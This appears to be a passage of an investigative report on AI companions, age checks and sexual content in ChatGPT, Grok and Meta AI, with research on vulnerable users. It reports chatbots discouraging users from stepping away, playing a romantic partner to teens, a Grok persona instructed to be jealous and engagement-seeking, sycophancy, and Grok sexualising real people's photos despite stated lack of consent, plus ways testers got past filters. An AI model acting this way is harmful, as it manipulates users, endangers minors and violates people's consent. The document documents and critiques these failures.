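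On accounts that OpenAI did treat as belonging to teenagers, ChatGPT refused every sexual or romantic role-play that the testers requested outright, both before and after the launch. It was less reliable when they wrote as if they were already in a relationship with it. When asked "Are you cheating on me?" or "Did you see any hot guys at the gym today?", it answered as a partner would. The filter appears to detect explicit romantic statements better than romantic situations.

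The rules on friendship made little difference in practice. Common Sense Media ran 168 prompts about development and relationships on accounts aged 13 and 17, and most replies after the launch were functionally the same as before. One tester wrote that friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much. ChatGPT acknowledged the concern, then replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." Robbie Torney, who directs the organisation's AI programmes, told Dupré (2026) that the new version wasn't acting very differently from the old one (*OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

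Results on mental health were mixed. For the 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource, the figures below show how the share of replies with each behavior changed.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The reviewers found much of the advice clinically sound. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the launch may not have caused the changes, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. OpenAI had replaced the models in ChatGPT on August 6, in the middle of the first round.

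The testers also linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on them for up to an hour. None of the parent accounts received an alert. In tests that ran for weeks, four alerts arrived, two of which took between three hours and three days. The organisation rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

### OpenAI's reply

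OpenAI called the testing flawed. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that most of it might have begun and ended before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). OpenAI had told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, but added this to its help pages only afterwards. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for longer than that and some for less. They had confirmed with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully launched, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*.

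The objection weakens the test of alerts, except for the accounts that had been linked long enough. It doesn't affect the findings on age prediction, which doesn't depend on a linked parent, or on how often ChatGPT named a hotline. Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* notes that the OpenAI Foundation pays part of the institute's costs, so the institute is not obviously hostile to OpenAI. OpenAI has not published either error rate for age prediction. It could answer the criticism by publishing both, measured on users whose ages it has verified.

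### How well the models keep the teen rules

OpenAI publishes scores for how its models behave when a user is identified as under 18. It introduced these tests in *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August update to that model's system card, a document on a model's safety tests. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.984 on sexual content, while its successor, GPT-6 Luna, reportedly scored only 0.904.

The score measures how well replies to a set of difficult conversations follow OpenAI's rules for teenagers, and a perfect score is 1. OpenAI takes the conversations from real use and includes some in which the user tries to get around the rules. If the score is the share of acceptable replies, failures rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6% of replies.

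OpenAI deliberately selects hard cases for these tests and warns against reading the scores as rates in ordinary use, so the result does not mean that a teenager who asks ChatGPT about sex now gets a forbidden reply one time in ten. OpenAI also tests the model without the separate filters that check ChatGPT's output. The fall would still matter if it is real, because a model that has become worse at hard cases relies more on those filters.

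The loss of 0.080 may be due to chance. In the August card, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.984 on sexual content, while the original GPT-5.5 Instant, an older ChatGPT model, scored 0.888. OpenAI reported no statistically significant differences between the new and old models on the teen tests, so that larger difference of 0.096 could also be chance. The likely reason is that the set of test conversations is small, but the card doesn't give its size.

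The result may also be out of date. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card for an update of October 29, 2026. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, applies the limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

These scores and the error rates of age prediction measure different steps, and a minor is protected only if both steps work. Suppose the system recognises 88 of 100 minors and the model then follows the teen rules in every conversation with them. The other 12 still get the adult rules because OpenAI believes they are adults, so improving the model's behaviour towards teenagers would not help them.

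### Grok and Meta AI

Grok has failed at a later step than ChatGPT. In Common Sense Media's January tests, it gave explicit content to accounts registered with a teenager's age, so a better age check would not have prevented this. SpaceXSI's terms set age limits but, outside Australia, do not provide for withholding adult content until the company has determined a user's age.

Meta AI's age check is harder to assess. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* page lists Meta AI as an "Unacceptable Risk", as it does Grok and now ChatGPT. But the rating covers each product as a whole, so it cannot show whose age check works best. ChatGPT refused sexual role-play on teen accounts and Grok engaged in it, yet both received the same rating. OpenAI has described its method in more detail than SpaceXSI has in its terms, which makes the failures of OpenAI's method easier to find.

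### The adults an age check lets through

An age check establishes only whether a user is over 18. Even if all three companies had a check that never passed a minor and never stopped an adult, it would pass a man of 43 whose wife died last month and who talks to a chatbot until four every morning. It would also pass a woman in a manic episode, or an adult who has begun to believe that the chatbot's character loves her.

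In ChatGPT, verification may even remove some of the widower's protection. If age prediction wrongly put him in the teen version, he would get more frequent reminders to take a break, and the assistant would refuse romantic role-play. Once Persona confirmed his age, OpenAI would lift those limits without anyone checking on his wellbeing.

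## Flirtatious characters and sexual content in Grok and Meta AI

On July 14, 2025, xAI added a virtual partner to Grok called Ani, an animated young woman in the style of Japanese cartoons. Elon Musk announced a "cool feature" for SuperGrok subscribers and told them to turn it on in the settings, Gizmodo reported. Ani brought up sex without being asked, whereas OpenAI spent months working out how to permit erotica on request.

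### How Ani keeps a user talking

Ani's personality comes from written instructions to the model. A text that someone posted online as *xAI Ani System Prompt* describes her as a 22-year-old goth from a tiny town who grew up with a small dog called Dominus and is "secretly a bit of a nerd". She likes quiet nights and people with unexpected passions, and dislikes small talk. These details give users something to ask about, and probably flatter those who spend their evenings talking to a chatbot.

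That copy is unofficial, but The Washington Post obtained and verified source code from Grok's website that contained blunter instructions. Ani was to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS" and possessive, expect the user's undivided adoration, shout expletives when jealous, and be "always a little horny". Instructions for the other companions told the model to create a "magnetic, unforgettable connection" and to add a fun question or a random story whenever the conversation stalled.

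If a user tells an ordinary assistant that he is about to have dinner with a friend, it might suggest a restaurant. Ani's instructions could lead a model to sulk or swear instead, and the user would then have to send more messages to soothe her before he leaves. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages language that isolates users, while xAI's instructions for Ani come close to encouraging it.

Ani also speaks and moves. TechDevNotes, an unofficial guide, describes background music and a voice that changes with her expression. It reproduces an instruction to keep some replies to a sentence or two, as in a real conversation. Short spoken replies let the user respond within seconds, whereas a long written answer often ends an exchange.

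An on-screen score tracks the user's relationship with Ani. The technology site Kocpc described an affection level that rises as the user chats with Ani, compliments her and spends time with her. According to CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, the scale runs from −10 to +15, and a user can lower the score by being rude. Ani behaves more intimately at high scores. The Christian Post relayed an NBC News report that Ani strips to her underwear if a user flirts with her enough.

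The game did not show players how much flirting was enough. Kocpc's tester talked to the character "for ages" and never got her to dance. On launch day a Japanese user complained on X that he had reached level 4 without unlocking the underwear, and that ordinary conversation didn't raise the score. Players who can't see the next threshold may well keep going in case it is close. They also have a reason to stay with Grok, because they would start from zero with any other character.

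xAI advertised the companions as a benefit for subscribers, so someone who cancelled could expect to lose Ani along with the plan. It isn't clear how strictly the company enforced this at first. The Japanese user wondered whether the free version lacked the underwear, which suggests that he was talking to her without paying.

xAI required female employees to provide recordings of their faces and voices to train Ani, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025). The company treated participation as a condition of the job, and the employees signed over the right to use their likeness commercially, with no time limit. Some worried about how xAI would use the data.

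### The children's setting and the British restrictions

Grok's app had a kids mode when xAI launched the companions. IBTimes UK reported that some users found Ani still active in that mode, although the mode filtered Bad Rudi, a foul-mouthed red panda, more strictly. These were users' own reports, not a systematic test. If they were right, xAI had a working filter for children but failed to apply it properly to its most sexual character.

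At the time, Apple's App Store rated the app suitable for ages 12 and up. 9to5Mac's *Grok may be breaking App Store rules with sexualized AI chatbots* noted that Apple's guidelines restrict sexual content and that the company usually enforces them. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, demanded that xAI remove Ani. Both Ani and the app remained available. When Common Sense Media tested Grok in January 2026, Apple rated it 13+ and Google rated it "T for Teen".

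The clearest change since then applies only in the UK. In October 2026 the communications regulator Ofcom announced that the company had stopped Ani and the other companions from having sexually explicit conversations with users there. The company had also stopped people with UK internet addresses from using Grok's image generator to make, view or share pornography.

Ofcom had asked for these restrictions to protect children, but a block by internet address doesn't distinguish children from adults, so British adults have lost the material too. The company avoided the errors of an age check this way, but a British teenager could still get around the block on images by making his connection appear to come from abroad. Ofcom says it will monitor how the company applies the restrictions.

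### What The Washington Post found inside xAI

In February 2026 the Post published an investigation of how xAI came to make such products. Its reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and X, and people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Many sources spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

In the spring of 2025, xAI sent a waiver to its human data team, which oversees hundreds of "AI tutors" who label Grok's outputs so that the model can learn from them. In the waiver, xAI asked employees to agree to work with "sensitive, violent, sexual and/or other offensive or disturbing content", and warned that this content could traumatise them. Two former employees confirmed receiving the waiver. Human resources later sent the team a note telling them to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit material.

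A stream of sexually charged audio soon arrived, according to a manager, including lewd conversations between people in Tesla cars and the cars' chatbot. An employee who worked on Grok's speech recognition said the team regularly trained it on sexually explicit conversations and sometimes on depictions of sexual violence.

xAI had originally told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed data, so that the model would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed that practice, according to two people. One of them, who worked on the image generator, was told that labelling AI-made nudes was fine. This was a loosening at the stage of training, where no outsider could see it. A company can rewrite a public policy in an afternoon, but a model that has learned from explicit examples keeps the ability until someone retrains it or builds a filter that works.

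Musk left his government post in May 2025 and became a constant presence at xAI, sometimes sleeping in the office. Two people told the Post that he repeatedly championed "user active seconds" in meetings, a measure of how long people spend conversing with Grok. A user who talks to Ani for an hour adds 3,600 seconds, ninety times as much as a programmer who gets a correct answer in 40 seconds. A wrong answer also adds more than a right one if it sends the programmer back for two more attempts.

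The Post presents the sexual material as part of this drive for popularity. The documents show that xAI warned its staff about explicit work, screened applicants for it, and wrote instructions meant to hold users' attention. The evidence of its motive is less direct. Employees who received the waiver only suspected that the company would now produce whatever attracted and kept users. The waiver also went out weeks before Musk left the government and began promoting his new measure in person. The turn towards sexual content therefore seems to have started before "user active seconds" became the company's preferred metric, though Musk could have wanted both from the beginning. Ani's instructions are the strongest evidence of motive, because making the character jealous and giving her questions for when a conversation stalls does little except keep users talking.

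For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. The team was responsible for major dangers, such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior staff handled other safety duties, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and in writing, that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities that might break the law. The teams also had trouble finding out which team at xAI to contact.

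Workers had seen such images well before the public did. In September, Business Insider (2025) reported that some xAI employees had encountered sexual material in their work, including AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, told the outlet that a company that doesn't draw a hard line against unpleasant content has to deal with more grey areas. OpenAI's engineers had reached a similar conclusion about erotic text.

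Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's detailed request for comment, and X did not respond to a separate one. After the scandal over Grok's images, xAI began recruiting people for its safety team, including someone to build models that detect abuse and threats to child safety.

### How the permission reached people who had not given theirs

Musk has said that Grok's limit for sexual images in the United States, with the adult setting on, would be "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", roughly what an R-rated film may show. This limit excludes real people, but a model that can draw an invented woman's naked body can also give it a real woman's face, and only a filter or a trained refusal prevents this.

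That protection was weak from the start. From spring 2025, the employee who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them. In June, a post on X about Grok's responses to such requests drew more than 27 million views. In August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for sexual images, according to TechSpot.

In December xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could then reply to a stranger's photograph, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and have the result appear publicly under the original post. An age check on the user would not have helped the woman in the photograph, who had not agreed to the edit, because the person asking may well have been an adult. Even a good filter can detect only that a picture shows a real person, not whether she consented.

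X's existing defences were poorly suited to images generated by Grok. Platforms usually catch child sexual abuse images by comparing uploads with a database of known illegal ones. An image that Grok has just made isn't in the database, so the comparison finds no match.

Use of Grok to generate images rose sharply on December 31, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted 311,762 images on X in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting then, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Some of the women pictured were actresses or influencers, while others appeared to be ordinary users. One woman wrote under an image of herself that she had not given permission and wanted it deleted immediately.

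Tools for making fake nudes had existed for years, but users had to look for them. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok made fake nudes for free on a mainstream social network and posted them where the victim and her acquaintances would see them.

### How many images Grok made

The most widely quoted numbers come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online abuse. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from those that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8, and used AI to help classify them. It found 12,995 sexualised images, of which 101 appeared to show children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The total for those eleven days was about 4.6 million images, so each image in the sample represents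 about 230:

12,995 × 230 ≈ 3 million sexualised images

101 × 230 ≈ 23,000 sexualised images that appear to show children

Chance matters little for the larger number, because the sample contained thousands of such images, but it matters more for the smaller one, which is based on only 101 cases. Another random sample could easily have contained 85 or 115, and the usual margin of error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for classification mistakes, such as the software taking a young-looking adult for a child.

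The centre also defined "sexualised" broadly, counting anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Musk's own bikini picture fits that definition. The figure of three million images is not a count of victims, because some of the images must have shown people who asked for them or people who don't exist.

Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images generated by Grok through one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. Separately, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 images and 50,000 requests.

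| | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000 | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 from January 1 to 7 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The shares differ about as much as their different definitions would suggest. The newspaper estimated 1.8 million images of women in nine days and called that figure conservative. Its agreement with the centre on the scale is useful because Musk had sued the centre in 2023 over earlier research on X. A court dismissed that case, and an appeal was pending when the newspaper published its estimate.

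Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This is a firmer claim than the centre made. The centre estimated how many sexualised images appeared to show children and did not give a minimum. An image of a child in swimwear may not meet a legal definition of abuse material.

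Musk said that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal. He attributed exceptions to hostile prompts and said the company would fix such failures as bugs. His statement about nakedness doesn't rebut the centre's finding, because most of the centre's criteria don't require nudity. The problem also extended beyond X. Indicator reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that traces child abuse material, had found that people used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

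### What xAI stopped, and what regulators have done

The first admission came from Grok's own account, which posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The model writes posts on that account, so this may not have been a considered statement by the company.

On January 8, X limited Grok's image creation to paying users. The number of images fell sharply, but critics accused the company of charging for abuse instead of ending it. On January 14, X barred Grok's account on the platform from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users worldwide. But it blocked users from creating such images from scratch only where they are illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

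The new rules left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis on X but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The Post found that American users could still make the banned pictures in the Grok app. Reuters reporters told Grok that the people in their pictures had not consented, and it still sexualised some of them, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

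In April, X's safety team repeated that it did not allow users to undress real people. WIRED then searched hundreds of public links on Grok's website and found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos of real women, including a member of Congress, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The companies didn't answer WIRED's questions, but the material soon disappeared. Creations on the site are private by default, so a search of public links can't show how much remains.

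Apple got xAI to change Grok faster than any government did. In January it warned xAI that it might remove Grok from the App Store, rejected the company's first set of changes as insufficient, and accepted a later version, according to a MacRumors report relayed in Головне в Україні's *Apple пригрозила видалити Grok з App Store через сексуальні дипфейки*. Testers could still sometimes get around the restrictions.

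Britain was among the first countries to act. Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on January 12 under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect people from illegal content. The Act covers images that users share on X, but it covers chatbots only in part, so Ofcom could not investigate how the separate Grok service created the images. The restrictions on Grok's app and on Ani in Britain therefore came from negotiation, not a ruling.

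By October Ofcom had finished gathering evidence on how X assessed the risk, handled complaints and moderated content, and was about to decide whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X did, it must publish a provisional view and let X reply before making a final decision. The inquiry had also already found that, in some circumstances, users who had never proved their age could see pornography on X that was supposed to be behind an age check. X has since fixed this.

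The European Commission opened its own investigation in late January under the Digital Services Act, which obliges large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The case was still open on December 3, 2026, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the Act. X is one of only two companies it has fined under the Act, according to Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users*. X's €120 million fine dates from December 2025, before the flood of images.

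Nearly a year later, neither regulator has penalised X for the episode, although Ofcom obtained changes to Grok in Britain.

### Meta's guidelines for its chatbots

Reporters revealed what Meta's rules allowed by testing its chatbots and later obtaining an internal document. Meta had not publicly announced any loosening. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the chatbots would flirt and engage in sexual role-play with teenagers. In August Reuters published passages from the internal guidelines in an article that Global News ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*.

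The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long and covered both Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. It set out which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the models. The company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

The guidelines allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One sample reply marked as acceptable admired the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* notes that a chatbot could not describe sexual actions to a child during role-play. The guidelines also prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable.

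The standards included a caveat that they did not necessarily represent "ideal or even preferable" behaviour, but this offers little protection in training. If a labeller marks a romantic reply to a child as acceptable, the label does not train the model to avoid it. Users are also likely to reward warm and flattering replies, as OpenAI discovered with GPT-4o, so a model trained on their feedback can drift towards anything the guidelines tolerate.

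Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which he said prohibit sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently.

The passages seem unlikely to have been a simple mistake, because they were worked examples with a boundary at age 13, and several departments had approved them. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office objected that the guidelines repeatedly described chatbots talking to children, even though Meta supposedly keeps children off its platforms. The office also complained that Meta had revised the text only when Reuters exposed it.

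Meta later added rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots but declined to give Reuters the updated guidelines, so outsiders have to infer the new rules from how the chatbots behave. Stone also said that the company had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about, including one that allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

Meta's guidelines for images of real adults were much stricter than Grok's practice. Chatbots had to reject a request for a picture of a completely naked Taylor Swift. If a user asked for a picture of her topless with her hands over her breasts, the model could instead show her holding an enormous fish. If Grok had followed such a rule in December 2025, most requests to undress women on X would have failed. A developer can evidently be careful about some groups of people and careless about others, which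 is a reason to judge its rules subject by subject.

Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that producing troubling material raises a different moral and technical question from letting a user post it, though the legal consequences are unsettled. The distinction also applies to Grok. X hosts someone else's image when a user uploads a fake nude, but when a user asks Grok for one, the company's own product makes and posts it.

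### Microsoft's refusal

Nine days after Sam Altman announced erotica for ChatGPT, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told a conference in California that simulated erotica was "just not a service we're going to provide" and that other companies would build it (Rogelberg, 2025, *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI*). Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI boss Mustafa Suleyman* reported that he promised the company would never build a sex robot.

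Suleyman objected to sexual avatars because he saw them as a step toward AI systems that imitate a conscious being, not because they were obscene. He had argued for some time that such systems are harder to regulate and serve people less well. He called this step "very dangerous" and said companies should make conscious decisions to avoid it.

Microsoft probably lost little by refusing. Its assistant, Copilot, comes with Windows and the Edge browser, and people don't choose an operating system for sexual content. Microsoft had also put $13 billion in money and computing power into OpenAI since 2019, so it could have gained from adult mode without offering anything similar itself. Suleyman's reasons may still be sincere, but a company with Grok's small audience would have given up more by following them.

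Altman defended the opposite choice on grounds of freedom. He wanted to "treat adult users like adults" and said that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He made the second remark in reply to Mark Cuban, an investor, who had predicted that parents would not trust the age check and would move their children to other assistants. If Cuban was right, customers would move in the opposite direction from the earlier example of two competing developers. The strict developer would gain from its rival's looser rules and have no reason to copy them. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Fortune asked for its view.

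Altman's and Suleyman's positions conflict less than they appear to. Altman was defending an adult's right to read and write what they like, which a company can respect by letting its model write explicit stories on request. Suleyman was warning about a machine that behaves like someone who wants the user. Ani behaves that way even when she is fully dressed, whereas a short story does not. As Ofcom describes them, the British restrictions stop Ani from talking explicitly about sex but not from acting jealous.

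## What is known about effects on vulnerable users

Most adults could probably read an explicit story from ChatGPT without harm. OpenAI's advisory council warned about people who might be harmed. Minors, isolated people, people prone to delusion and people in crisis are most at risk. These groups overlap, and people move in and out of them. A recent widower, for example, may be isolated and in crisis now but neither in two years.

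### Why the same product affects people differently

Minors are still learning what to expect from a partner. An explicit scene may give them a false idea of sex, but with a companion persona they practise a whole relationship. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) warns that companions that rush intimacy and resist a break-up could teach even 18- to 25-year-olds "distorted scripts" for love. A model that always agrees also gives a teenager no practice in handling disagreement.

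The assistant's persona probably affects isolated people more than the erotica does. They have few others to spend time with, and the character is available at any hour and asks about their day. If they find it easier to talk to than people, they may stop seeking human company.

People prone to delusion are most at risk from an agreeable model. Someone who believes that aircraft are following him needs a listener who doubts it, but a chatbot has only his messages to go on, so it has little evidence with which to challenge him. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 users of AI companions for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, and one warned of "AI-guided delusions" for this reason. A persona that claims to be real adds to the danger. A woman in a relationship with DeepSeek, a general assistant, told Chen and Hiniker that it had called its own existence "simply the truth".

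Someone in crisis needs the conversation to change direction, but a model playing a lover may stay in character, particularly if the user has asked for an uninterrupted scene. A model that tends to agree with users may also agree that their situation is hopeless. The erotic content itself is probably a smaller risk for this group, though embarrassment about it could stop users from showing the conversation to anyone who might help.

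Researchers have tested some of these expectations, but rarely on the people most at risk.

### The four-week trial of ChatGPT

The best experimental evidence on a general assistant comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three ways of talking and one of three kinds of topic.

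| | What participants got | Average minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Text | ChatGPT's default behaviour, in writing | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | A more professional manner | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | A more responsive and expressive manner | 6.16 |
| Open-ended topics | Any subject they liked | 6.02 |
| Personal topics | A daily prompt, such as what they were most grateful for | 5.12 |
| Non-personal topics | A daily prompt, such as how history shaped technology | 4.92 |

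Every condition used GPT-4o. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (including distress at being separated from it) and problematic use (meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences).

On average, participants ended the four weeks slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not compare participants with non-users, and they note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

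The conditions made modest differences. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those who used either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed, and those who used the engaging voice were the least dependent. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The trial therefore does not support the idea that a warm manner makes people dependent when they use a chatbot for a few minutes a day over a month.

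That comparison was between people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, so it leaves out any harm warmth could do by keeping them talking. People given the engaging voice spent 42% more time with ChatGPT than those who typed, and 11% more than those given the neutral voice. The advantages of voice also faded with longer daily use. At high use, people with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than people who typed.

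### Why the heaviest users' results don't show harm from use

The finding that attracted most attention was that participants who spent more minutes a day with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. The link was strongest for dependence. If the coefficients are points per extra minute, ten more minutes a day went with about one more point on the five-point dependence scale and 0.3 more on the four-point loneliness scale.

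The researchers assigned the manner and the topic at random, but the participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum. If 50 of them went through a break-up in the second week, they might become lonelier, have more empty evenings and talk to ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day instead of five. The heaviest users would then be the loneliest at the end, even if talking to ChatGPT had no effect on loneliness.

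Adjusting for starting scores removes differences that existed before the trial, but not those that arise during it. However, the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use only after a week of chatting, so those starting scores already include any effect of that week.

A trial could settle the question by randomly assigning how long people may talk to an assistant. If people limited to five minutes a day ended up less lonely than people with no limit, the extra use would be the likely cause of the difference.

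The trial could also have missed serious harm. The average participant spent 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT and the heaviest user less than 28, far less than someone who talks to a chatbot for four hours a night. Participants were nearly 40 on average, and 72% had never used a companion chatbot, so the results are weak evidence about teenagers or people who seek out an artificial partner.

### Heavy users in ordinary traffic

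OpenAI and MIT ran a parallel study of people who were already using ChatGPT. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affectionate language or pet names. No person read the conversations. The researchers compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's advanced voice mode with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 people sending the most voice messages on at least one day.

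A survey of ChatGPT users drew 4,076 responses, 2,333 from a random sample and 1,743 from power users. The two groups gave similar answers. Only a minority of either group considered ChatGPT a friend, though power users were slightly more likely to do so and slightly more upset when its voice or personality changed. In the conversations, most users were neutral or focused on a task, and a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues.

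The survey was limited because people chose whether to answer and the questions appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while the voice mode had at first been available only on phones. The study also shares the trial's main weakness, because power users chose their own level of use.

OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025 partly because A/B test results looked good. Such tests measure average effects, so a change that pleases 99 people a little and harms one badly will register as an improvement. To detect that harm, a company has to look separately at its heaviest and most emotional users.

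### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated what share of its weekly users showed possible signs of serious trouble. The table converts these shares into numbers of people, for the 800 million weekly users it had then and for a billion, assuming the shares have stayed the same.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Of 800 million | Of 1 billion |
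|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The rows overlap, because one person can show several signs, so adding them up would overstate the total.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, checked them with outside clinicians, and used them to look for signs of distress in its traffic. It treats a user's attachment to ChatGPT as a concern when the attachment seems to come at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations, so simply liking ChatGPT should not qualify.

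Because these signs are rare, small detection errors can distort the estimates. Suppose that 500 users in a million (0.05%) show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500 would report 700 people, or 0.07%. It would have wrongly flagged only 0.03% of the users without such signs, but these false alarms would make up 43% of the people it reported. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve.

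It published neither the error rates nor the data, so outsiders can't tell whether the figures are too high or too low. A novelist writing about a manic character could be counted by mistake, while a man in a manic episode who discusses only his business plan might be missed. The weekly figures also understate how many people are affected over a year, since different people are in crisis in different weeks.

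The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply from the model was acceptable. This rate does not measure how well the company identifies people in distress.

The figures show how many vulnerable users a change to ChatGPT's default behavior could reach. If a new tone worsened the condition of one in a hundred of the 560,000, it would harm 5,600 people. Even perfectly accurate figures would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone ill, because any large population includes people who are psychotic or suicidal, and many of them now use ChatGPT.

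OpenAI also has some evidence that models treat such users differently. Clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations about emotional reliance and found 42% fewer undesirable answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Many users had found GPT-4o warmer and missed it after it was removed. OpenAI made both models and selected the replies, and the comparison doesn't measure what happened to users afterwards. Still, it suggests that the model people prefer may handle their attachment worse.

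### Whether a companion relieves loneliness

Research on companion apps is more relevant to erotic or romantic use. The best-supported benefit is short-term relief of loneliness. Chen and Hiniker cite *AI companions reduce loneliness* (2026), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues. Fang and colleagues list several earlier studies that found relief even after brief use.

A chatbot's effect on loneliness depends on what it is compared with. In a preregistered experiment, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested a highly supportive chatbot against a randomly chosen human peer. The peer reduced loneliness more over time, according to beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

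A chatbot that fills an empty evening may help, but it may do harm if it takes the place of a friend. *Love, Actually?* (2026), a randomised trial by Jiaming Jiang and colleagues, found that chatbots sometimes take the place of friends. Chen and Hiniker report that, for some groups, a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with other people.

People may respond differently partly because the chatbot seems more human to some than to others. According to Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, using a companion affects a person's social life partly through this perception. If that is right, Ani's face, voice and jealousy could matter more than her explicit vocabulary.

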